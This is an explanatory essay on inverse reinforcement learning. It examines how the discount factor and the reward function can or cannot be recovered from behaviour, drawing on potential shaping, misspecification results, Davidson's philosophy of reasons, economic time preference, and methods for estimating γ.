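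An engineer who only wants a machine to imitate the agent in the same setting can use any of these rewards with its matching γ. But the choice matters when the aim is to understand the agent's preferences, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### Potential shaping

Engineers working on a different problem discovered how rewards that fit the same soft-optimal policy at the same γ are related. A robot that receives a reward only when it reaches a distant goal learns slowly, so engineers often add smaller rewards for progress. This practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away,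 and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

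A cyclist who moves towards the goal gains potential and loses it again on the way back, so without discounting, riding in a full circle earns no extra reward.

With discounting, the extra rewards also cancel. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and because it comes one step later, its discounted contribution is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, the next move cancels the term in Φ(s₂), and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent can't affect because it depends only on the starting state. The Q values of all actions in a state therefore fall by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best and soft-optimal probabilities don't change.

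The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that Evan Porteus had published this kind of result in 1975. Ng and colleagues added a partial converse. If the transition probabilities could be anything, potential shaping is the only addition to a reward that is sure to preserve the optimal policies.

For the same policy and the same γ, any two of the rewards that Cao and colleagues describe differ by potential shaping averaged over the possible next states, where the potential is the difference between the two choices of v. Even more rewards are consistent with the behaviour of a strict optimiser, because lowering the reward for an action it never takes doesn't change what it does.

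The cancellation works only if the γ in the shaping formula is the agent's own discount factor. If the designer uses γ but the agent discounts by γ′, the terms in Φ(s₁) from the first two moves add up to (γ − γ′)Φ(s₁) instead of zero. Every later step leaves a similar remainder, so the agent in effect receives an extra (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) for every move. That amount depends on where the agent goes, so it can change the agent's choices.

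In the waiting example, let the potential be 3 in the state with the prize and 0 everywhere else, and let the designer use γ = 0.9. Shaping raises the reward for the waiting step from −1 to 1.7 and lowers the prize from 3 to 0. For an agent with γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 1.7 before and after the change. For an agent with γ = 0.5, the change raises the value of waiting from 0.5 to 1.7. This agent switches from taking to waiting if it is a strict optimiser, and waits 67% of the time instead of 38% if it is soft-optimal.

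Some changes to the reward don't affect behaviour at any discount factor. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never alters what a strict optimiser does in any environment. In the waiting example, the agent would have to keep receiving the added constant at every step after the end, or it would have a new reason to wait. For a soft-optimal agent, σ must also be multiplied by the same number as the rewards. No such change can turn the patient agent's rewards into the impatient agent's. Both agents receive 1 for taking and −1 for waiting, which rules out any rescaling or added constant, yet the prize is 3 for one and 9 for the other.

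### When the assumed discount factor is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if an analyst assumes the wrong discount factor γ, none of the standard behavioural models can guarantee that the recovered reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. They supposed, however, that a small error in γ would have only a small effect on which policies the recovered reward favours.

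In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They proved that if the analyst's value for the discount factor γ is wrong by any amount, however tiny, the recovered reward may be further from the true one than any chosen threshold below 0.5, which they consider a very large distance. The result holds for every environment in which the agent's actions make some difference to what happens next.

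Potential shaping explains how a tiny error in γ can have such a large effect. Suppose that the agent's true γ is 0.91 and the analyst assumes 0.9. One reward that fits the observed 67% exactly at 0.9 assigns 1 to taking, 899 to the waiting step and −997 to the prize. At 0.9 the two large numbers almost cancel, and waiting is worth 1.7. At 0.91 the discounted prize outweighs the 899, and waiting is worth about −8.3. The analyst would then conclude that the agent ought to take the 1, although it waits two times out of three.

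Few analysts would believe in a prize of −997. If the analyst knows that taking is worth 1 and waiting costs 1, and estimates only the prize, then assuming a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.91 changes the estimate from 2.97 to 3. The theorem is about the worst case when the reward function can be anything, and it doesn't imply that typical errors are large. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, but add that the restricted set must still contain the true reward, which is hard to ensure.

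Their earlier paper gives an extreme example of such a restriction, in which only one transition in the environment has a reward. They say that the discount factor then has no effect on which policies are optimal. This is true of the waiting example if taking and waiting are both worth 0, because a strict optimiser with any γ above 0 will wait for the prize. But it isn't true in general. For example, an agent might choose between an even chance of reaching a prize on the next step and a certainty of reaching the same prize five steps after that. It should prefer the certainty only if γ⁵ exceeds one half, which means a γ above about 0.87. And if the agent is soft-optimal, its log-odds of waiting in the simplified waiting example are γR, so the observer still can't separate its patience from the size of the prize.

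Assuming the wrong temperature σ matters much less than assuming the wrong γ. If an analyst has the right γ but assumes a σ twice the true value, the recovered reward is also twice the true reward, apart from any potential shaping. This reward still ranks every policy in the right order, as Skalse and Abate showed for the standard soft-optimal models.

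## When is a recovered reward a reason for acting?

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2020) note in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* that explaining behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning usually means finding a reward under which the behaviour is approximately optimal. By that standard, a patient agent's reward and a different reward that produces the same behaviour in an impatient agent are equally good explanations. But at most one of them can describe what the agent actually wanted, so a reward must meet a stricter standard to count as the agent's reason for acting.

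The philosopher Donald Davidson proposed an account of acting for a reason in a 1963 essay, reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. Pro attitudes are wishes in a broad sense, from passing urges to moral principles. Davidson called this pair of wish and belief the primary reason, and argued that it also causes the action. In his example, a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same act, but the man has a reason for it only under the first description, because he wanted light and believed that the switch would provide it.

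The reward function corresponds only roughly to the wish, and the transition probabilities only roughly to the belief. In Davidson's example, James goes to church to please his mother, either because he enjoys pleasing her or because he thinks it is his duty. A positive reward for pleasing her fits both motives, so it doesn't show which one he has.

The transition probabilities usually describe the world as the analyst knows it, but the agent may believe something else, as Sally did after Anne moved the object. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that a recovered reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. For example, a person who seems to like staying at home may have children to look after.

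The discount factor has no obvious place in Davidson's scheme. It isn't a wish for anything in particular, because an agent whose rewards are all zero has nothing to pursue, whatever its γ. It also isn't a belief about where actions lead, because two people can agree on every transition probability and still differ in γ. But it determines how much of an action's appeal comes from its consequences, so it affects which wish and which belief the analyst names.

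### Ends and means

Suppose a woman walks to a bakery in the rain. The walk takes two steps, one to a corner and one on to the bakery. Each step has a reward of −1, and the bread has a reward of 4 when she gets there. She can also stay at home or turn back at the corner, and either choice is worth 0. Her γ is 0.9, and she is soft-optimal with σ at 0.5. Going on from the corner is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4, or 2.6, and setting out is worth about 1.3. She sets out on 94% of mornings and almost never turns back.

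The value of any action has two parts:

$$Q(s,a)=\underbrace{r(s,a)}_{\text{as an end}}+\underbrace{\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')}_{\text{as a means}}$$

The first part is what the action is worth in itself, and the second is what it is worth for the sake of what follows. If the analyst knows that staying at home and turning back are worth 0, the analyst can infer the total value of each step of the walk from the woman's choices, but not how that total divides into the two parts, which depends on γ.

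At γ = 0 only the first part is left, as in the waiting example, and the analyst reports rewards of 1.3 for setting out and 2.6 for going on. On this account she walks because she likes walking in the rain, and she likes the second half of the walk about twice as much as the first. The bread plays no part in the explanation, and neither does her belief that the road leads to a bakery, because the transition probabilities no longer affect the calculation.

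At γ = 0.6, if the analyst keeps the reward for the bread at 4, the recovered rewards are about −0.2 for setting out and +0.2 for going on. She appears to dislike the rain slightly until she reaches the corner and to enjoy it slightly from there. If the two halves of the walk are alike, this is odd and should make the analyst suspect that the assumed γ is too low. The two halves have the same reward, −1, only at γ = 0.9. The whole walk is then unpleasant, and she puts up with it for the bread.

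Davidson discusses a similar case, in which someone pulls weeds because he wants a beautiful lawn. He accepts that a person who wants the lawn, and believes that weeding is the way to get it, also wants to weed. The 1.3 for setting out could therefore stand for a genuine pro attitude, but one that she has only because she wants the bread. Davidson also observes that people who say they did something "for no reason" usually mean that they had no further reason, beyond wanting to do it. A reward recovered at γ = 0 explains every action this way, as something the agent wanted to do for no further reason.

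Even with the right γ, the recovered reward may not be the woman's reason for going to the bakery. She might want bread and know that the bakery sells it, but go only because she has promised to meet a friend there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he held that the reason a person acted on can be identified only as the one that caused the action. An analyst could look for the cause by comparing what she does on mornings when the friend is there with what she does on mornings when he isn't.

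Causing a movement isn't enough to make a desire the reason for it, either. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, points out that Davidson's 1963 essay gives only necessary conditions for acting for a reason, and quotes a later example of Davidson's. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His wish and belief caused the movement, but he didn't choose it. An inverse method that treats every recorded movement as a choice would count this one as evidence of what he wanted. It would infer the wish correctly, but the wish wasn't his reason for loosening his grip.

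Some philosophers reject Davidson's view that reasons are mental states. Hans-Johann Glock contrasts it with the view that reasons are the things a person believes or desires. On this second view, the woman's reason is the bread, or the fact that the bakery sells it, rather than her desire for it. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, argues that Davidson's answer has caused confusion about reasons, and offers an account meant to preserve the role of the agent's own reasons. An analyst who assumes that γ is 0 will miss the woman's reason whether it is the bread or her desire for it.

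### Three readings of a low discount factor

If γ is to help explain an agent's behaviour, it should stand for something about the agent. A low γ can mean at least three things: the agent cares less about later rewards, expects not to receive them, or fails to think that far ahead.

Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, reserve "time preference" for caring less about later satisfaction simply because it comes later. They use "time discounting" for any reason to give a future consequence less weight, including uncertainty and changing tastes. Early economists discussed several such reasons. In 1834 John Rae blamed much extravagance on the uncertainty of life. He called sailors and soldiers "prodigals" and claimed that people who spent lavishly in unhealthy climates lived economically once they moved to healthy parts of Europe. In 1889 Eugen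 von Böhm-Bawerk suggested that people lack the ability, or don't make enough effort, to imagine what they will want later.

In 1937 Paul Samuelson replaced this psychology with a single discount rate ρ, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1/(1 + ρ). He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a discounted sum. Economists adopted the model anyway, and Frederick and colleagues attribute its success largely to its simplicity and resemblance to compound interest.

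Each reading places γ differently in Davidson's scheme. Caring less is an attitude, although it is an attitude to the timing of every reward and not a wish for any particular thing. Expecting not to receive a reward is a belief. Failing to think ahead means that the agent lacks a belief, or has it but doesn't use it. (Strictly, this is a short planning depth and not a discount factor, and a model that treats one as the other can go wrong.)

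The reading in terms of expected loss has an exact mathematical form. Suppose that an agent doesn't discount at all, but that after every step the whole process ends with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does, and brings no further reward. The process reaches step 1 with probability γ, step 2 with probability γ², and step t with probability γ^t. If T is the number of steps that take place, the expected total reward is

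$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary discounted sum. The Bellman equation is also the same, because the agent continues to the next state with probability γ and otherwise reaches the end, which has a value of zero. An agent that is certain to continue but discounts by 0.9 therefore behaves exactly like one that doesn't discount but has a 10% chance of being stopped after each step. The expected number of steps before the end is 1/(1 − γ), the same as the effective horizon.

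*A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration* (2018) gives both interpretations, and its examples of an ending are a cancelled contract and the agent's death. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses the ending interpretation to choose γ for an industrial process. If a controller acts once an hour and the process has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, γ should be about 0.999998.

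The equivalence holds only if the chance of ending is constant and the agent can't affect it. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that a single γ may be inaccurate when the chance of ending depends on states or actions. Rae's sailor can reduce his risk of drowning by taking a job ashore. If he spends freely only because he expects to drown, he has a reason to take the job, and a sailor who is merely impatient lacks that reason.

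An agent may also not know how large the risk is. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives what happens if the process ends at a constant rate λ per unit of time, and the agent's beliefs about λ follow a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b. Averaging the chance of survival over those beliefs gives

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,p(\lambda)\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{(1+t/b)^{a}}$$

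This is a form of hyperbolic discounting, which is steep for short delays and shallow for long ones. With a = 1 and b = 10, the average rate is 0.1. A reward 10 steps away keeps 50% of its weight, compared with 37% if the rate were known to be 0.1. A reward 100 steps away keeps 9%, compared with 0.005%. Distant rewards keep more weight when the rate is uncertain because a process that lasts that long probably had a low risk of ending.

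Hyperbolic discounting is often associated with preference reversals, but this agent shouldn't have any. If it revises its beliefs about the risk correctly as time passes, the relative weight of two future rewards stays the same. An agent that does reverse its preferences must be doing something other than discounting for risk and revising its beliefs correctly.

### A person who does not save

Suppose a woman can spend £1,000 today or put it into a scheme that will pay her £2,000 in ten years, and she spends it. For simplicity, treat pounds as units of reward. An analyst can explain her choice with a discount factor γ of 0.9 per year, because 0.9¹⁰ × £2,000 is about £697, which is less than £1,000.

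She may care less about rewards the later they come, as the discount factor describes. Or she may value later rewards fully but believe that the scheme has a one-in-ten chance of collapsing each year. Or she may never think more than three years ahead, and so not consider a payment due in ten years. Her refusal fits all three explanations, but they imply different responses to three changes in the offer.

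| What the low γ stands for | The scheme pays after five years | The government guarantees the payment | An adviser works through the ten years with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cares less about later rewards | She saves (£1,181) | She still spends (£697) | She still spends |
| She expects not to receive them | She saves (£1,181) | She saves (£2,000) | She still spends |
| She doesn't think that far ahead | She still spends, because five years is also too far | She still spends | She saves |

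Shortening the delay can't show whether she cares less about later payments or thinks she may lose them, because both multiply the payment by 0.9 for each year. In either case she should start to save when the delay falls below about 6.6 years. If she doesn't think more than three years ahead, she should start when it falls to three. Raising the payment can also distinguish this third case from the first two. At £4,000 in ten years, saving is worth £1,395 to her in the first two cases, but if she never considers year ten, she will still ignore the payment.

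Only the guarantee distinguishes caring less about later rewards from expecting to lose them. She may do both, in which case the two discount factors multiply. If she cares 5% less about a reward for each year of delay and sees a 5% risk of losing it each year, her combined γ is about 0.9. The guarantee removes the risk and raises γ to 0.95, which makes the scheme worth about £1,197, enough to change her mind.

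Real interventions are harder to interpret, because an adviser who works through the plan may also reassure her about the risk or make her feel that she ought to save. She may have no money to spare, or expect to be richer in ten years and so need the £2,000 less. Her choice may also depend on interest rates. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* notes that (1 − γ)/γ can be read as an interest rate, which is about 11% when γ is 0.9. If she has a debt at 11%, paying it off is better than the scheme, however patient she is.

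Choices about money are therefore an imperfect measure of patience. *Measuring Time Preferences*, a review of studies of how people make trade-offs over time, concludes that factors other than time preference partly drive choices between earlier and later payments. Frederick and colleagues found "spectacular variation" in estimated discount rates across studies and even within them. They attribute it partly to differences in how researchers put the questions, and partly to the mistaken assumption that the same considerations apply equally to every choice. Rae's story about climates has the same form as the guarantee, because the people stay the same while the risk falls. But he relied on personal observation, and people who moved to Europe may have changed their habits for other reasons. (Rank-dependent discounting in Zheng's vervet monkeys, when they compete for food, may be another case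 of expected loss.)

### The objection that γ is only a convention

A critic can deny that γ represents anything. Behaviour doesn't determine the reward even when γ is known, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also proves, and the conversion formula can offset any change in γ by changing the reward. The critic concludes that choosing γ is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the woman in the rain really wants the bread or likes the walk.

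Unlike two temperature scales, however, two converted rewards agree only as long as the environment stays the same. Suppose the bakery closes for good and the woman knows it. With her true reward and a γ of 0.9, she should now set out on 13% of mornings (the soft choice rule always allows some pointless walks). An analyst who assumed a γ of 0.6 when recovering her reward will predict 53%. An analyst who assumed 0 will still predict 94%, because the recovered reward for setting out never depended on the bread.

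A change in delay has a similar effect. If the bakery moves further away and the walk takes three steps in the rain, she should set out on 62% of mornings. But the reward recovered at γ = 0 still predicts 94% if the analyst keeps the same reward for leaving home.

To convert the reward again after the environment changes, the analyst still needs the original reward and the original γ. The conversion formula requires the value of each state in the new environment, and the analyst can calculate these values only from the originals. A critic who replies that the analyst should reconvert after each change therefore concedes that a converted reward is harmless only while the original is kept.

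One psychological theory also implies that people have a γ of 0. Frederick and colleagues describe the view of the economist William Stanley Jevons and his son Herbert that people care only about their immediate satisfaction, and that far-sighted people act as they do because looking forward to something is pleasant now. On this theory, the woman enjoys the walk because she is thinking about the bread, and she would stop enjoying it if the bakery closed. The theory can therefore make the right prediction, but only because the reward for walking now depends on what she expects to find at the end, which a fixed number for each state and action can't represent.

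The reply to the critic fails when the bakery, the road and the delay all stay the same, and also when the only change is to the immediate reward of the choice at hand. Suppose a neighbour offers the woman something worth 1 to stay at home one morning. Setting out is worth 1.3 under all the converted rewards, so the predicted probability that she'll go is about two-thirds under each of them.

In these cases, choices provide no evidence about γ, but the analyst may have other evidence. For example, the analyst could ask the woman why she is out in the rain. Speaks quotes Davidson's remark that people can be wrong about their own reasons but usually know them without evidence. If she says that she wants bread, her answer counts against the explanation that she enjoys the rain, although it doesn't give a precise value for γ.

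### Is impatience a preference or an error?

Suppose the analyst has established that the woman who spends her £1,000 discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 a year. It is still unclear whether this discounting is a preference to be respected, like a taste for bread, or a mistake.

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou treated discounting the future as a mistake. He wrote that "our telescopic faculty is defective", so we see future pleasures on a diminished scale. Frederick and colleagues describe this as a kind of cognitive illusion. Böhm-Bawerk also thought people systematically underestimate their future wants. On this view, a low γ is like poor eyesight, and a person who acts on it gets less of what she would want if she saw clearly.

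Frederick and colleagues provide some support for the other side. They report that people often depart from Samuelson's model, for instance by discounting hyperbolically, without regarding this as a mistake. These choices also don't necessarily violate any principle that people think they should follow. This evidence concerns the shape of discounting, not impatience as such. But if people can reject the standard model's constant rate without making a mistake by their own standards, it is hard to see why they must accept a particular rate. Samuelson himself denied any connection between the utility in his model and welfare, though economists later used the model as a standard for public policy.

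The three readings settle part of this dispute. If she spends because she doesn't think ten years ahead, and saves as soon as an adviser helps her think that far, Pigou's description fits her well. If she spends because she fears that the scheme will collapse, whether her choice is reasonable depends on whether the risk is real, which an analyst can check against the scheme's accounts. The case is harder if she has a guarantee, has thought the plan through, and still prefers the money now. Observing more of her choices won't show that she is wrong, because the disagreement is then about whether a later satisfaction ought to count as much as an earlier one.

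Davidson's account doesn't decide this case either. He holds that a reason justifies an action only in the "somewhat anaemic" sense that there was something to be said for the action from the agent's point of view. He also allows that a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing. Likewise, a low γ might be part of the true explanation of why she spends the money, even if she wishes she were more patient.

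The answer affects what an analyst would recommend. If her γ of 0.9 is a preference, making her join the scheme costs her £303, because she gives up £1,000 now for a payment worth £697 to her. If it is an error and a year's delay should make no difference, making her join gains her £1,000.

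## Can the reward and the discount factor be learned together?

An analyst can learn both the reward and the discount factor from choices in which the delay changes but the rewards stay the same. In the waiting example, the patient agent (γ = 0.9 and a prize of 3) and the impatient agent (γ = 0.3 and a prize of 9) both wait 67% of the time when the prize comes one step later. If the delay is one step longer, an agent that waits still loses 1 immediately, but then nothing happens for a step before it collects the same prize. The prize now has a weight of γ² instead of γ, so the log-odds of waiting are γ²R − 2. The patient agent waits about 61% of the time and the impatient one about 23%.

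These frequencies are enough to calculate both unknowns. If L₁ and L₂ are the log-odds of waiting when the delay is one step and two steps, then L₁ + 2 equals γR and L₂ + 2 equals γ²R, so

$$\gamma=\frac{L_2+2}{L_1+2},\qquad R=\frac{(L_1+2)^2}{L_2+2}$$

γ is 2.43/2.7, or 0.9, for the patient agent and 0.81/2.7, or 0.3, for the impatient one. In statistical terms, such choices identify γ, meaning that unlimited data would determine its value. But an analyst who watched the patient agent make each choice about 110 times would estimate its γ with a standard error of about 0.1.

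The 2 in the formula is the reward for taking plus the penalty for waiting. If the analyst doesn't know this sum, a third delay provides the missing information.

| Steps until the prize | Patient agent waits | Impatient agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 61% | 23% |
| 3 | 55% | 15% |

With L₃ as the log-odds for three steps,

$$\gamma=\frac{L_2-L_3}{L_1-L_2}$$

The subtractions remove the unknown cost, and the division removes the temperature σ if that is unknown too. (The formula assumes that every extra step has the same discount factor, which is false for hyperbolic discounting.) But the analyst now needs far more data to reach the same standard error of 0.1, with about 500 observations of each choice for the impatient agent and about 31,000 for the patient agent. One more step makes so little difference to a patient agent that chance variation easily hides it.

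All of this assumes that only the delay has changed. If the patient agent finds the extra step unpleasant, with a reward of −1.8, it waits 23% of the time, like the impatient agent. The same happens if its prize is an ice cream that melts during the extra step and is worth 1 instead of 3. An experimenter can choose prizes that don't lose value and make the wait uneventful. Someone who observes behaviour in the field has to argue that these conditions hold, because they can't confirm it from the choices alone.

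### Exclusion restrictions

Economists call this kind of assumption an exclusion restriction. It excludes a variable from the immediate reward but allows it to affect what happens later. In the waiting example, the variable is the length of the delay.

Not every such variable reveals γ. When the city adds a lane to the main road, jams become less likely, but the driver presumably dislikes them as much as before. Her choices before and after the change show how much she minds the back streets, and that γ times her dislike of a jam is 4.5. But the analyst can't separate γ from the dislike, because the two are multiplied together in both cases. To separate them, the analyst would need a similar jam that comes later in the journey.

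Economists usually make another assumption first. For any given γ, the behaviour leaves one free number per state, as Cao and colleagues' formula shows. Economists remove this freedom by normalising, which means fixing the reward of one reference action in every state, often at zero. For someone deciding whether to buy a car, the reference action might be to buy nothing. If P₀ is the table of transition probabilities for the reference action and π₀ lists how often the agent takes it in each state, then setting its reward to zero in the formula (with σ at 1) gives

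$$v=-(I-\gamma P_0)^{-1}\log\pi_0$$

This normalisation fixes the value of every state, which determines the rewards of all the other actions. The analyst gets exactly one reward function whatever value of γ they assume, so normalising doesn't reveal how patient the agent is.

Setting a reward to zero can also be a substantive assumption. In the waiting example, an agent that has waited can only collect the prize, so collecting has to be the reference action in that state. Setting its reward to zero removes the prize from the model. The analyst must then explain the 67% by giving waiting itself a reward 0.7 higher than taking, and will predict 67% for the longer delays too, whatever γ is.

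Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that an exclusion restriction can identify γ once the analyst has normalised the reward and fixed the distribution of its hidden part. Their restriction concerned a mixture of the immediate reward and what follows from it, so its plausibility is hard to judge. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord (2020) worked with restrictions on the immediate reward alone, for example that the reward is the same in two states that lead to different futures. Such a restriction gives an equation in which γ is the only unknown. The equation can have several solutions, but only finitely many.

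The waiting example shows how this happens. Suppose the analyst knows that the prize is 3 but doesn't know the cost of waiting, and has data for delays of one and two steps. Then

$$L_1-L_2=3\gamma-3\gamma^2=3\gamma(1-\gamma)$$

For the patient agent the difference is 0.27, which fits a γ of either 0.9 or 0.1. An extra step of delay has little effect on a very patient agent because it hardly minds waiting. It also has little effect on a very impatient agent, which already had almost no interest in the prize and must be waiting because it likes to wait. Data for a three-step delay would distinguish the two, since the patient agent would wait 55% of the time and the impatient one 60%.

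Even a restriction that identifies γ in principle may help little in practice. In a 1987 study, John Rust modelled how the maintenance manager of a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to replace a bus's engine. Replacing an engine is expensive, but it saves money later because running costs rise with mileage. Rust fixed γ at 0.9999 a month because he could not estimate it precisely from his data, and other high values fitted almost equally well. A less patient manager cares less about the later savings, but will replace engines about as often if replacing one costs less. Because Rust was also estimating the replacement cost, a lower estimate of that cost could largely offset a lower γ.

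### A reward built from a few features

Machine learning researchers rarely state exclusion restrictions, but they impose many whenever they write the reward as a weighted sum of a few features. Each feature has the same weight wherever and whenever it occurs, and anything that isn't one of the features has no effect on the reward. These restrictions rule out most of the converted rewards that would fit the behaviour at other discount factors, so the analyst can often estimate γ.

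The estimate then depends on the list of features. The impatient agent waits 67% of the time with a one-step delay and 23% with a two-step delay. Suppose the analyst knows that taking is worth 1. One analyst uses the feature "has decided to wait", which occurs once and has a reward of −1, and recovers a γ of 0.3 and a prize of 9. Another uses the feature "a step spent waiting", which has a reward of −1 at each step. With a two-step delay, the log-odds of waiting are then −2 − γ + γ²R, and the best estimates are a γ of 0.48 and a prize of 5.7. Both analysts fit the two percentages exactly, but for a three-step delay the first predicts 15% and the second 11%.

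An analyst can sometimes tell from the data that the features were poorly chosen. If the second analyst uses the same features for the patient agent, the only γ that fits is 1.43, which would mean that the agent values rewards more the later they come. The analyst should conclude instead that the agent's reward has no penalty for each step.

### Fitting both by maximum likelihood

Giwa and Lee (2021), in *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, extended the maximum entropy method to estimate the feature weights and γ together, which they believed had not been done before in inverse reinforcement learning. Their opening example shows how assuming the wrong γ can produce the wrong reward. An agent with a γ of 0.35 can end up with a reward of 1 or a reward of 10, and one of the states has a penalty of 8. The agent chooses the reward of 1. When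 Giwa and Lee applied the ordinary maximum entropy method with an assumed γ of 0.9, they recovered a reward of 0.5 in place of the penalty of 8. An agent that optimised the recovered reward took a different first action from the original agent.

Their method keeps the trajectory formula but treats γ as another unknown. If the data contain m trajectories, the quantity to maximise is the average log-likelihood,

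$$\ell(w,\gamma)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\tau}\sum_t\gamma^t\,w^{\top}\phi(s_t,a_t)-\log Z(w,\gamma)$$

where the outer sum is over the observed trajectories. The computer starts with random values and repeatedly moves the weights and γ in the direction that raises ℓ. For the weights, that direction is the difference between the observed and predicted feature totals, as before. For γ, it is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\gamma}=\Big[\sum_t t\,\gamma^{t-1}\,w^{\top}\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]_{\text{observed}}-\Big[\sum_t t\,\gamma^{t-1}\,w^{\top}\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]_{\text{predicted}}$$

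with both brackets averaged over trajectories. The factor t gives rewards more influence the later they come. If the real agent collects more late reward than the model predicts, the computer raises γ, and if it collects less, the computer lowers γ.

Giwa and Lee tested the method on simulated agents whose γ they knew. In a five-by-five grid where each move succeeds with probability 0.7, the estimates were usually within 0.02 of the true value when only a few squares had a reward, and within 0.03 when many did. With a true γ of 0.8 and rewards on many squares, the estimate rose from 0.79 to 0.80 as the number of trajectories rose from 150 to 240. In a driving task with 400 states, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, they recovered values of 0.55 and 0.95 exactly. However, they report only a few of their trials, and every agent in those trials had a constant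 γ and a reward made from the features in the model, as the method assumes.

The random starting squares in the grid probably help a great deal. An agent that starts from many squares faces the same goal at many distances, so the data contain the variation in delay that was needed to separate γ from the prize in the waiting example. Giwa and Lee attribute the better results to sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere. But sparsity alone isn't enough, because γ and the prize couldn't be separated even in the version of the waiting example where the prize was the only reward.

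Zheng points out that if the agent is assumed to be a strict optimiser, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour with any γ, because it makes every action optimal. Maximum likelihood avoids this answer unless the agent behaves at random, because a model with no rewards gives every trajectory the same probability. But it doesn't remove the trade-off between γ and R, and Giwa and Lee acknowledge that different combinations of parameters can have the same likelihood.

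### Zheng's corrections

Zheng also found errors in the method, one of which affects how the computer calculates its predictions. The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all is usually impossible. The computer instead works out how often the modelled agent visits each state. In the usual maximum entropy algorithm, it adds up these visits over the whole trajectory. That is no longer enough when γ is an unknown, because a visit at step 2 and a visit at step 20 have different weights. Zheng's version therefore stores a separate table for every step:

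$$P_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}P_t(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,p(s'|s,a)$$

P₀ is the distribution of starting states in the data. Each table lists the probability of being in each state at a single step t. The computer can multiply these probabilities by γ^t when calculating the feature totals, or by tγ^(t−1) when working out which way to move γ.

The other dispute is whether the computer will find the best answer. Giwa and Lee claim that the log-likelihood is concave in the weights and γ jointly when no reward is negative. A concave function has no lower peaks to get stuck on, so a computer that keeps moving uphill ends at the highest point. Zheng proved that the log-likelihood is concave in the weights alone but could not prove it for the weights and γ together, and showed that the discounted sum of rewards in the log-likelihood is neither concave nor convex.

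A variant of the waiting example shows that the claim is false. Let waiting have a reward of 0, so that no reward is negative, and let taking have a reward of 1. The log-odds of waiting are then γR − 1, where R is the prize. Suppose the agent waits 85% of the time. A γ of 0.9 with a prize of 3 predicts this, and so does a γ of 0.3 with a prize of 9. Their midpoint, a γ of 0.6 with a prize of 6, predicts 93% and fits worse. The fit is therefore not concave in γ and R together, because a concave function can't be lower at the midpoint than at both ends.

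On real data from foraging monkeys, Zheng held the weights fixed and computed the likelihood for 50 values of γ. The curve was convex up to about 0.6 and concave after that. It kept rising until it peaked near 0.98, so in this case a search over γ alone would still have found the best value. Without concavity, that isn't guaranteed in general, so analysts should start the search from several places and compare the results.

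Even the best fit can give the wrong γ if the trajectory formula doesn't describe how the agent chooses. Zheng gives an example with three states. From either of the first two, an agent can move to the third for a reward of 1 or switch to the other for no reward. Nothing more happens once it reaches the third state. The agent has two moves and a γ of 0.1. A soft-optimal agent whose policy doesn't change with time takes the reward on its first move 70% of the time, on its second move 21% of the time, and not at all 9% of the time. The trajectory formula gives 56%, 23% and 21%. Under that formula, the agent is nearly indifferent on its second move because discounting has reduced the reward from 1 to 0.1.

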